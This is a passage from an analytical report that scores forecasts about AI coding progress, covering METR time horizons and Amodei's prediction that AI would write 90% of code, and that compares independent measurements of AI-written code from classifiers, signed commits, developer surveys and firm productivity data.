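GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes imply a k of about 0.8 and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 50% horizon had to grow 3.5 times to reach eight hours. METR's original study, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5's successors would have reached eight hours in late August 2026, so Schrittwieser was predicting slightly faster progress than the long-run trend.

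Progress was much faster. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a 50% horizon first published as 14.5 hours. METR corrected an error in its method in March, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gave about 12 hours in April. By either figure, a model had passed the eight-hour mark over four months before the forecast was due. The forecast was therefore met on time at the 50% success rate Schrittwieser chose, with a stretch factor of about 0.5.

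Part of the improvement came from agents that could work on a task for longer. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a long task can fill it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to prune its history as the window filled and continue from the important parts, which is called compaction. Willison points out that Claude Code was already doing something similar.

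The exact horizons are less certain than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the horizons were lowered by that much, Opus 4.6's would have been about five hours. Even then, if horizons were doubling every four months, models would have passed eight hours by about May, so the verdict on the 50% reading still holds.

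At the stricter standard of 80% success, the forecast of an eight-hour horizon by the end of June was probably missed. Opus 4.6's first published horizon at that standard was 63 minutes. Reaching eight hours would have required almost three doublings in a little over four months, when one or two would have been normal. METR's measurements were also nearing their upper limit. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its enlarged set still had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models' abilities, and in May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

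### What a 50% success rate leaves out

The hours in an eight-hour time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person. METR explicitly rejects reading them as the time an agent can work unaided. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may never run for eight hours.

The people whose times set METR's scale were also new to each task. They had about five years' experience on average but, like a new hire or a freelancer, had never seen the code. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so an eight-hour task on METR's scale can take the engineer whose job is in question well under a day.

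On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks those are has to check everything, and checking eight hours' worth of unfamiliar code is a substantial job.

A working day also usually includes many tasks. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives just under a 60% chance of success on a single eight-hour task. If the day is instead eight separate one-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all eight right is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so at least one task would fail on about five days out of six.

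Work that nobody checks might require a success rate of 95% or more, and the data at that level are poor. Taken literally, the Opus 4.6 curve reaches 95% at tasks of about three minutes. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2, so the usual curve fits badly in that range. In the same analysis, which covered 228 tasks and 26 models, extending the horizon from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than extending it from 3 minutes to 30. This supports the view that progress since GPT-5 has been substantial, but it gives no reliable figure for the longest task one could leave to a model unchecked.

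Unlike much ordinary work, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and can be checked automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on work that employees at OpenAI and Google gave their models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports those observed horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because METR's horizons for these models were themselves inferred from another index of AI capability, and because employees may have set some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Still, such errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 16 minutes and a working day. If "autonomously work for full days"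 meant that an employer could assign a day's ordinary work and rely on the result, the forecast was missed.

### Amodei's forecast at Davos

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei predicted that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). The window opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027, so the forecast is not yet due. Because Amodei hedged the prediction, a miss should count less against him.

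The best evidence in its favour is the length of the tasks that models now complete. METR revised its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on a new set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The week is a rough figure because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, but it is still far longer than the 45 minutes that Cognition allowed Devin in 2024.

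The case against it starts with code quality. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers, who decide what enters a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark released in October 2026, grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's November comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

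A score of 49.1% doesn't mean that the model can do half of an engineer's job. Reviewers also send back human engineers' changes, and an agent that responds to comments could get more of its work accepted on a second attempt. But each FrontierCode problem begins after someone has decided what needs changing. An agent that handled engineering from start to finish would have to make many of those decisions itself and produce changes that no one else had to fix. On this benchmark, the best models often fail to produce such changes.

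Evidence about the decisions comes mostly from research work, which is only a partial guide to software engineering. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

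The prediction that AI will do "all" of software engineering is therefore on course to be clearly wrong. Whether AI will do "most" of it depends on how one measures the work. If coding takes 20% of engineers' time, according to Cognition's review, an AI that did all the coding would also have to do more than three-eighths of the remaining work to do most of the job. Agents already do some of the testing, debugging and documentation. They may be close to that level at Anthropic, but almost certainly not across the industry. Little can change before the deadline, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete will grow by only about a third by mid-January.

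The prediction is provisionally a miss on the industry reading, the one Nolan's account supports. On the company reading, "most" will probably be impossible to resolve from public evidence. Anthropic publishes the share of merged code that Claude writes, but resolving the prediction would require the share of engineering tasks, weighted by the time they used to take, that agents now finish without an engineer planning or correcting the work.

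## The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code, March to October 2025

On 10 March 2025, ten months before Davos, Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, asked him how AI would affect jobs. Amodei expected a complicated mixture of people doing more and people losing work. He took programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there.

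In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that after twelve months AI may be "writing essentially all" of it. The six months ended on 10 September 2025. The twelve months ended in March 2026, but Amodei said only that this second outcome "may" happen.

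Amodei predicted that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these tasks. He expected AI to eventually take over "all those little islands" too, but he gave no date.

Amodei's forecast was very bold, whoever's code he meant. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. At Google, AI's share was a little over a quarter in October 2024. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly disagreed with Amodei the day after the forecast. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quotes Krishna as expecting "more like 20-30% of the code".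 He gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored.

### Whose code Amodei meant

Amodei introduced the forecast with the phrase "what we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside Anthropic and so supports the company reading. He also knew much more about how his own engineers worked than about programmers at banks or carmakers. Redwood Research adopted this reading because it gives the forecast a better chance of being right.

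The industry reading fits the rest of Amodei's answer better. Froman had asked about employment in general, and Amodei went on from programming to "every industry" without mentioning Anthropic. A chief executive speaking to a foreign-policy audience would normally say so if by "the code" he meant only his own company's. Fore, writing three days later, took Amodei to mean "all the code produced".

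Amodei's later defence of the forecast also suggests that he meant the industry. In October he said that it had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic worked with. If he had been talking about Anthropic all along, he could simply have said that he was right. The industry reading is therefore more natural, and judging the forecast by Anthropic alone is a concession to him.

### From "70, 80, 90%" to "absolutely true"

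The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025), the first press verdict, appeared in the first week of September, a few days before the six months were up. Its reporters had asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but those figures would have to be badly wrong for the true share to be 90%.

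That month Amodei said, "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude." Redwood Research, which quotes the remark, points out that 70% is very different from 90%. At 70%, people write three times as much of the code as at 90%. Amodei may have been giving a range across teams, or he may not have known the exact figure. He also said that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. That would be a bad reason to reject it, but The Information had compared the forecast with estimates of code share, not layoffs.

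In October, Amodei went further in a conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its annual conference, Dreamforce. Amodei said that some people thought the forecast was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was doing so "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

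That answer considerably weakens the claim. If AI writes 90% of the code on teams that produce a third of a company's code, and 30% of the rest, its overall share is only 50%, even though 90% is accurate for many teams.

Several outlets still led with the stronger version. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) opened with the claim that AI models generated approximately 90% of the code used within the company. The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code* began with a similar figure for the whole firm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East made the same claim in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Readers who saw only these headlines and openings would not have learned that Amodei retreated from the claim as soon as Benioff asked about it.

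The March forecast had lost a qualification in the same way. A photo caption in Fore's article used "will" instead of Amodei's "may" for the prediction that AI would write all code within a year. Some months after the due date, ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* presented Krieger's remark as validation of the forecast, though the remark could at most have shown that the forecast came true late.

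Redwood Research mostly blames Amodei rather than journalists for the confusion, because he never clearly corrected his first statement. It was more worried by his failure to admit the error than by how bold the forecast was. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* criticizes the forecast itself less, arguing that someone who only wanted to look clever would have said two years, and would still have looked clever if it happened in six months. Both views could be right, since a sincere forecaster can still defend a forecast misleadingly afterwards.

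### Greenblatt's adjudication

Ryan Greenblatt based the October 2025 Redwood Research assessment on Amodei's three public statements, a remark by an Anthropic employee and private conversations with others at the company. The employee had said at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. Greenblatt concluded that this claim was "straightforwardly false". He thought AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company.

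Greenblatt's 50% is an informed estimate. Anthropic had published no company-wide figure, and outsiders cannot check what its employees told him privately. The company's later disclosures make his estimate plausible. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. If it had grown steadily from 3% to 80% between those months, it would have been about 44% in October 2025. Growth was probably not that steady, but 50% is much more consistent with those two figures than 90% is.

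Greenblatt also specified which code he would count. An AI company needs such a rule because its models write enormous amounts of code during training, with no engineer involved. Some of it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and is rewarded for success. Engineers or other AI models build the "environments" for this practice.

| Type of code | Does it count? |
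|---|---|
| Code merged into a codebase that colleagues use or the company may deploy | Yes |
| Merged code that nobody would have written without AI, if employees sometimes write that kind of thing | Yes |
| Training environments that AI develops and employees might otherwise have built | Yes |
| Training environments that AI generates automatically in bulk | Probably not |
| One-off scripts that nobody merges | Probably not |
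| Code that models write while practising, and synthetic data | No |

These answers depend on whether the code is the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done. Contractors' work doesn't qualify. The rule favors Amodei in one important way, because it counts extra code in full even if that code exists only because AI made it easy to write. Its main weakness is that Greenblatt wrote it after the due date, when he already had a view of the answer. But it is close to what software engineers usually mean by the code they have written, and he also said what the result would be under a broader count.

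Counting anything at all useful probably puts AI's share closer to 90% than to 50%, by Greenblatt's estimate, because people often hand small, disposable jobs to AI, such as a script that plots one experiment's results. Suppose AI writes 50% of merged lines and 95% of throwaway lines, and let r be the number of throwaway lines for each merged line. The combined share is

s = (0.5 + 0.95r) / (1 + r).

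The share passes 70%, the midpoint between 50% and 90%, once r exceeds 0.8, so Greenblatt's statement can hold even if there are fewer throwaway lines than merged ones. Reaching 90% requires r = 8, or eight throwaway lines for every merged one. Even if AI wrote every throwaway line, there would have to be four for every merged line. Anthropic's staff may have produced that much throwaway code, since AI research involves many short experiments, but no public data show whether they did.

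Greenblatt's estimate of 9 to 15 months put the event between December 2025 and June 2026, a stretch factor of 1.5 to 2.5 relative to the six-month end of Amodei's range. For May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic still gave the share of merged lines only as "more than 80%". If that share was below 90%, the stretch factor is at least 14/6, or about 2.3, and Greenblatt's range was at best barely long enough.

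### What "a little over 1 bit" assumes

Greenblatt guessed that he would have gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei if he had published a full set of probabilities. Reproducing that number requires a probability from each man, and neither had stated one.

Greenblatt assumed that Amodei put the chance at about 65% by month six, which is a reasonable conversion of "three to six months". If the event had the same chance of happening each month until it happened, a median of four and a half months would imply 60%. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail but gave no figure, so this section assumes that a doubter like him put the chance at 20%.

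The event did not happen by month six, at least by Greenblatt's rule. Amodei had given that outcome 35% and the doubter had given it 80%, so the doubter's lead is

log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits.

The Brier scores are 0.65² ≈ 0.42 for Amodei and 0.20² = 0.04 for the doubter.

The doubter's exact probability has little effect on the size of the lead, much less than the probability assumed for Amodei. Someone who gave the event a 30% chance would lead by 1 bit, and someone certain it would fail would lead by only 1.5 bits.

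| Assumed chance for Amodei | Lead of a doubter who gave 20% | Amodei's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 bits | 0.25 |
| 65% | 1.2 bits | 0.42 |
| 80% | 2.0 bits | 0.64 |
| 90% | 3.0 bits | 0.81 |

The last row would apply if Amodei meant "three to six months" to cover 80% of the possibilities, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and 10% of a later one. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said he was 70 or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. That suggests 65% is not a harsh assumption, though his confidence about code may have been different.

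The result also depends on which code counts toward the total. If all the throwaway scripts count, and they brought the share to 90% by September, Amodei was right and outscores the same doubter by log₂(0.65 / 0.20), or 1.7 bits. The choice of denominator therefore changes the result by almost 3 bits, more than any row of the table does.

### Is the adjudication too harsh?

Taylor's verdict, "False in the relevant sense", drew objections in *Dario Amodei*, a comment thread about the forecast. One reader doubted that it was charitable to treat the forecast as being about Anthropic. The reader argued that AI might write a larger share of code at companies doing routine work, full of boilerplate and small variations on familiar patterns, than at a company building something new. The reader conceded that Anthropic had extra reasons to use its own product and nothing to stop it.

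Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI startup Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he put the share significantly lower for backend code, which runs behind the scenes. A company that mostly builds simple websites could well have had a higher share of AI-written code than Anthropic.

If a judge may pick the most favourable company, the forecast comes true almost automatically. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of its Winter 2025 startups. Those companies were in the programme around the time Amodei made his forecast. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the forecast had come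 true "at least at some places". By that standard, it was probably already true when he made it, so it predicted nothing. Anthropic is a fairer choice because its chief executive made the forecast and it has since published figures.

The same commenter thought that lines were a natural measure of the amount of code, even if they are a poor measure of productivity. Taylor was too strict in calling lines irrelevant, since Amodei himself described the forecast to Patel as one about "90% of the lines of code". But the reply in the thread was that a script could easily generate huge numbers of lines, and that merged code at big technology companies was a much better population to measure. AI's share of that code was probably also below 90% at the time, so the forecast probably failed even with lines as the measure.

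Amodei's main complaint is that people expected too much of a 90% share. He called it "a very weak criterion" and placed it at the bottom of a scale. The next steps are AI writing all the code, then AI doing 90% and later 100% of engineers' tasks, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% only after that. He put the overall speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20% in February 2026, up from about 5% six months earlier, close to the forecast's due date.

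One reader of Redwood Research's assessment found such low numbers hard to believe, and would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain if AI wrote 90% of committed code and engineers kept its quality up. If coding takes 20% of an engineer's time, the figure in Cognition's review of Devin, and AI removes 90% of that work, the engineer saves 18% of the working day and does the same work about 1.2 times as fast (1 / 0.82), before counting time spent checking the AI's code. A fourfold gain would require AI to take over much of the other 80% too, or to produce a lot of useful extra code.

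Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a review of the forecast a year later, suggested that AI's share had risen largely because it was generating extra code. People might be writing about as many lines as before while AI generated ten times as many, which would put AI's share at 91%. Much of the new code would be in apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built.

Amodei is therefore right that a small speedup does not refute the forecast. Greenblatt agreed, and based his verdict on merged lines. The October reports are harder to reconcile with Amodei's later figures, because MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported him as saying that teams were roughly ten times more productive. A team can speed up far more than the company as a whole, since other work becomes the bottleneck. Still, a tenfold gain on many teams would be surprising at a company where coding models had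 recently sped up work by about 5% overall.

### Verdicts on the three-to-six-month forecast

On the company reading, the forecast was not met on time when measured by merged lines. Greenblatt's estimate of 50% could be off by 20 points in either direction without changing that. It is less clear whether Anthropic has reached 90% since. For example, if Claude wrote 82% of merged lines in May 2026 and auto-generated files made up another 9%, Claude would have written 82/91, or 90%, of the lines written by either a person or Claude.

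If one-off scripts count, the company reading can't be resolved. Greenblatt allowed that the forecast might be true if code was counted very broadly, and Anthropic's leaders later estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. But there is no dated figure for September 2025, and by the sums above, it would have taken a great many scripts to reach 90%.

If the forecast is read as covering the whole industry, it missed by a wide margin at its due date. Daring Fireball wrote in March 2026 that AI's share of all new code might well have passed 90% by then, but cited no measurement. That is possible if the share includes code that people generate and throw away, but unlikely for code that companies merge, since even Google, which builds its own models, has reported 75%.

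| Reading | What counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Merged lines at Anthropic | Not met on time; possibly met late |
| Company | All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Cannot be resolved |
| Industry | Merged code at companies generally | Missed |

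## Independent measurements of AI-written code, 2025 and 2026

Nobody keeps a record of all the code that professional programmers write, so outsiders have to estimate AI's share of it. Some researchers look for AI's style in the code, some count the changes that coding agents sign, and others survey programmers. For 2026 alone, their estimates range from less than 1% to 47%, mostly because they measured different things.

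### Recognising AI code by its style

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions (blocks of code that each do one job) from human-written ones in the programming language Python. They collected 4,000 human-written functions, including a sample from 2018, before AI models could write useful code. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a function from the description. Because the two versions did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style.

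Daniotti and the same co-authors published the final version in *Science* in January 2026. The classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on functions left out of the training data. This means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function chosen at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work 96% of the time. Its average true-positive rate was 0.95.

The classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of functions it flags differs from the share that AI wrote. Let d be the share it flags, t the share of AI-written functions it catches, and f the share of human-written functions it flags by mistake. If AI wrote a share y of the functions, then d = ty + f(1 − y), which rearranges to

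y = (d − f) / (t − f).

If d is 31%, t is 95% and f is 5%, AI's share is 29%. If f were 10% instead, perhaps because programmers had picked up habits from the AI code they read, the same d would imply a share of 25%. The researchers included some human-written functions from later years in the training data to allow for changes in style.

The researchers applied the classifier to about 5 million functions from open-source projects. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions from developers in the United States, 23% or 24% in Germany and France, and about 20% in India. The preprint had reported 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China.

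According to the *Science* abstract, AI "currently" writes 29%, but the data end in December 2024, over a year before publication and two months before Claude Code came out. The figure is therefore a baseline for Amodei's March 2025 forecast and can't show whether the forecast came true. If he meant the whole industry, AI's share would have had to rise from under 30% to 90% in about nine months for him to be right.

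The study also covers only open-source Python and counts only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, which excludes small edits. The classifier was trained on code from models such as GPT-4 and is somewhat less accurate on code from newer ones. Retraining helps, and a figure for 2026 would require retraining it on code from current agents.

### Counting the commits that agents sign

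Coding agents often label the code they commit. Claude Code normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author, and anyone can search public projects for that line. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.8 million commits with this line by 185,517 people over 13 months.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. In projects with at least one commit signed by an AI tool, the signed share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The signed share across all projects must be lower, because these figures exclude projects with no signed commits.

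AI's share of lines is probably higher than its share of commits. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by one agent, OpenHands, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. If AI commits were twice as large on average, 6.7% of commits would contain about 13% of the added lines. That is far below 90%, but it is only a minimum because signatures miss a lot of AI-written code.

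The size of the gap depends on the tool. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude's own account, but 850,157 when they also searched for its signature in commit messages. A separate dataset contained more than 814,000 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex, yet Khosravani and Mockus could trace only 843 commits to it. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's signature. The code editor Cursor left no detectable commits, although almost 29,000 projects contained a configuration file for it. Programmers can also switch signatures off or commit an agent's work by hand, and autocomplete leaves no signature.

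Even signed commits are hard to count. Khosravani and Mockus found about 1.7 million from Claude Code between March 2025 and April 2026. That is less than a quarter of the 7.8 million in the other study, which covered a similar period. Copies of the same project may account for some of the difference, and the archive is missing many recent commits. Those gaps distort the AI share only if human and AI commits are missing at different rates.

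In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 active GitHub projects of reasonable size for agents' configuration files, signed commits and labelled pull requests. On 21 February 2026, 22.2% of the projects had at least one of these. Only 61% of the projects with configuration files also had detectable AI commits. The researchers assumed that commits would likewise reveal only 61% of the projects that used agents but had no configuration files, which raised the estimate to 28.7%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reported a range of 15–19% for mid-October 2025.

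These figures measure adoption, and a single signed commit is enough for a project to count as an adopter. Among projects that had both configuration files and detectable AI commits, only about 5% had AI help on most of their commits. Adoption can therefore grow quickly while AI's share of the code stays low.

The analyst firm RedMonk reported the lowest figure. Its *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* covers about 24,000 commits to 15 heavily used open-source projects in the first half of 2026. Fewer than 1% of the commits carried an AI marker, and almost half the projects had no marked commits. RedMonk favoured projects written in C, an older language in which programmers use agents less, and describes the result as a lower bound. The maintainers of such projects also have more reason than most to reject unsolicited code.

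### Asking programmers

Surveys can cover private code, which the other methods can't. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025. It asked them what percentage of the code they had "committed or contributed" was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The 979 people who answered this question gave an average of 42%, which has been widely quoted. Respondents put the share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024, and they expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

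Sonar's average of 42% probably overestimates the share of code that AI wrote, because Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the past year. JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used AI tools at work in January 2026. If the other 10% wrote all their code by hand, including them would lower Sonar's average to about 38%.

The word "assisted" has a larger effect, because respondents can count code they mostly typed themselves. If AI wrote all of the lines in half of the code behind Sonar's 42%, and 30% of the lines in the other half, then AI wrote about 27% of all code.

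Respondents were also estimating from memory. An agent can produce hundreds of lines in a minute, and its user may overestimate AI's share of the code by forgetting how many of those lines they later deleted. Daniotti and co-authors point out that workers may also under-report their use of AI to avoid being judged. In a survey limited to AI users, overestimation of code share seems more likely to dominate.

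JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers a better question in a survey between May and July 2026. It asked what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month fell into each of three categories. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives the averages.

| Category | Average answer | Scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully generated by AI agents" | 47% | 42% |
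| "Written by you with some AI assistance" | 38% | 34% |
| "Fully written by you without any AI assistance" | 27% | 24% |

The answers add up to 112% because developers chose from ranges, such as 41–60%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range. For example, if a developer's real split was 45%, 45% and 10%, JetBrains would record 50.5%, 50.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111.5%. Scaling the averages is a rough correction, since the error may differ between categories.

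After scaling, AI's share is 42% if only fully generated code counts and 76% if assisted code counts too. The same developers gave both answers, so the 34-point difference comes from the definition. The 76% is well above the 55% that Sonar's respondents had expected for 2026. AI use may have grown faster than they expected, but the 76% also includes code written with "some" assistance, a looser standard than Sonar's "significantly assisted".

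Individual developers differed widely from the averages. About 22% said agents wrote more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote no code without AI. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers were above the 80% mark, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. China had the lowest share of the six countries in the 2024 GitHub data. Either that ranking is out of date, or the GitHub data poorly represented Chinese programmers, many of whom use a rival site.

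### Whether more AI code means more software

If programmers had kept typing as much as before, a 29% AI share would have meant 41% more code, because 1 / (1 − 0.29) = 1.41. Daniotti and co-authors found that moving from no AI use to 29% was associated with only a 3.6% increase in a developer's commits. Experienced developers accounted for all of the gain, and early-career developers had no significant increase. The researchers think that errors in measuring each person's AI use make the estimate too low. Commits also vary in size, but the result suggests that in 2024 AI mostly replaced code that programmers would otherwise have typed.

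The best evidence on agents comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, covering 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after it adopted AI tools with the change over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all.

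This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some firms than others, for reasons mostly unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but the estimated gains would be too high if firms tended to buy agents just as they started to expand.

| Measure of coding | Gain from AI assistants | Gain from coding agents |
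|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that teams completed in Jira, a program for tracking work. They found small increases that could have been due to chance, and for agents they could rule out a gain of more than 12%. They also predicted how long each task should take and found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden some progress.

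They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Data from Faros AI, another company that tracks engineering work, are consistent with this explanation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports that among the 22,000 developers in those data, review times, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 27% said it took less.

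A 30% rise in lines of code is consistent with AI writing 23% of the code if people typed as much as before, or 90% if they typed almost nothing. The study is better evidence about whether a high AI share leads to more finished software than about the share itself. Even a firm where AI wrote 90% of the code might not finish much more software unless it also found a way to review the extra code.

### METR's trials and the forecasts made for them

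METR's 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools it tested are so old. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

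| Source | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The outside experts were further off than the developers. The economists forecast that tasks would take 0.61 times as long with AI as without it, but they took 1.19 times as long, nearly twice the forecast. The trial was small, and *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, but all the forecasts were far outside that range. The developers' estimate afterwards is also a reason to be cautious about surveys, since people who can't tell whether AI sped them up may not know how much of their code it wrote.

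METR published a follow-up in February 2026, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The first trial had found a slowdown of almost the same size as the returning developers' speedup, but *Vibe Coding* describes their result as essentially unchanged.

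The follow-up probably understates the benefit of AI. Some developers stayed out of the study, or withheld certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those developers and tasks. METR called its data "very weak evidence" for this reason. The follow-up also provides little evidence about the models of November 2025, which many programmers regarded as a turning point.

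### What the estimates imply for an industry-wide forecast

| Source | Population | Unit | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and co-authors | US developers, open-source Python | Functions | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Sonar | Professionals who use AI | Committed code, generated or assisted (self-estimate) | October 2025 | 42% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Active GitHub projects | Projects with any trace of an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
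| Khosravani and Mockus | Open-source projects with a signed AI commit | Commits | March 2026 | At least 6.7% |
| RedMonk | 15 key open-source projects | Commits | First half of 2026 | Under 1% with a marker |
| JetBrains | Professional developers | Code for work, fully written by agents (self-estimate) | May–July 2026 | 47% |
| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms | Lines added after adopting agents | January 2021 to March 2026 | 30% more |
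| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced open-source developers | Time per task | February–June 2025 | 19% longer |

Only the two surveys cover professional code broadly enough to test an industry-wide forecast, and JetBrains' is better. It has more respondents, includes people who don't use AI, and separates generated code from assisted code. Its main weakness is that it weights all developers equally, however much code they produce.

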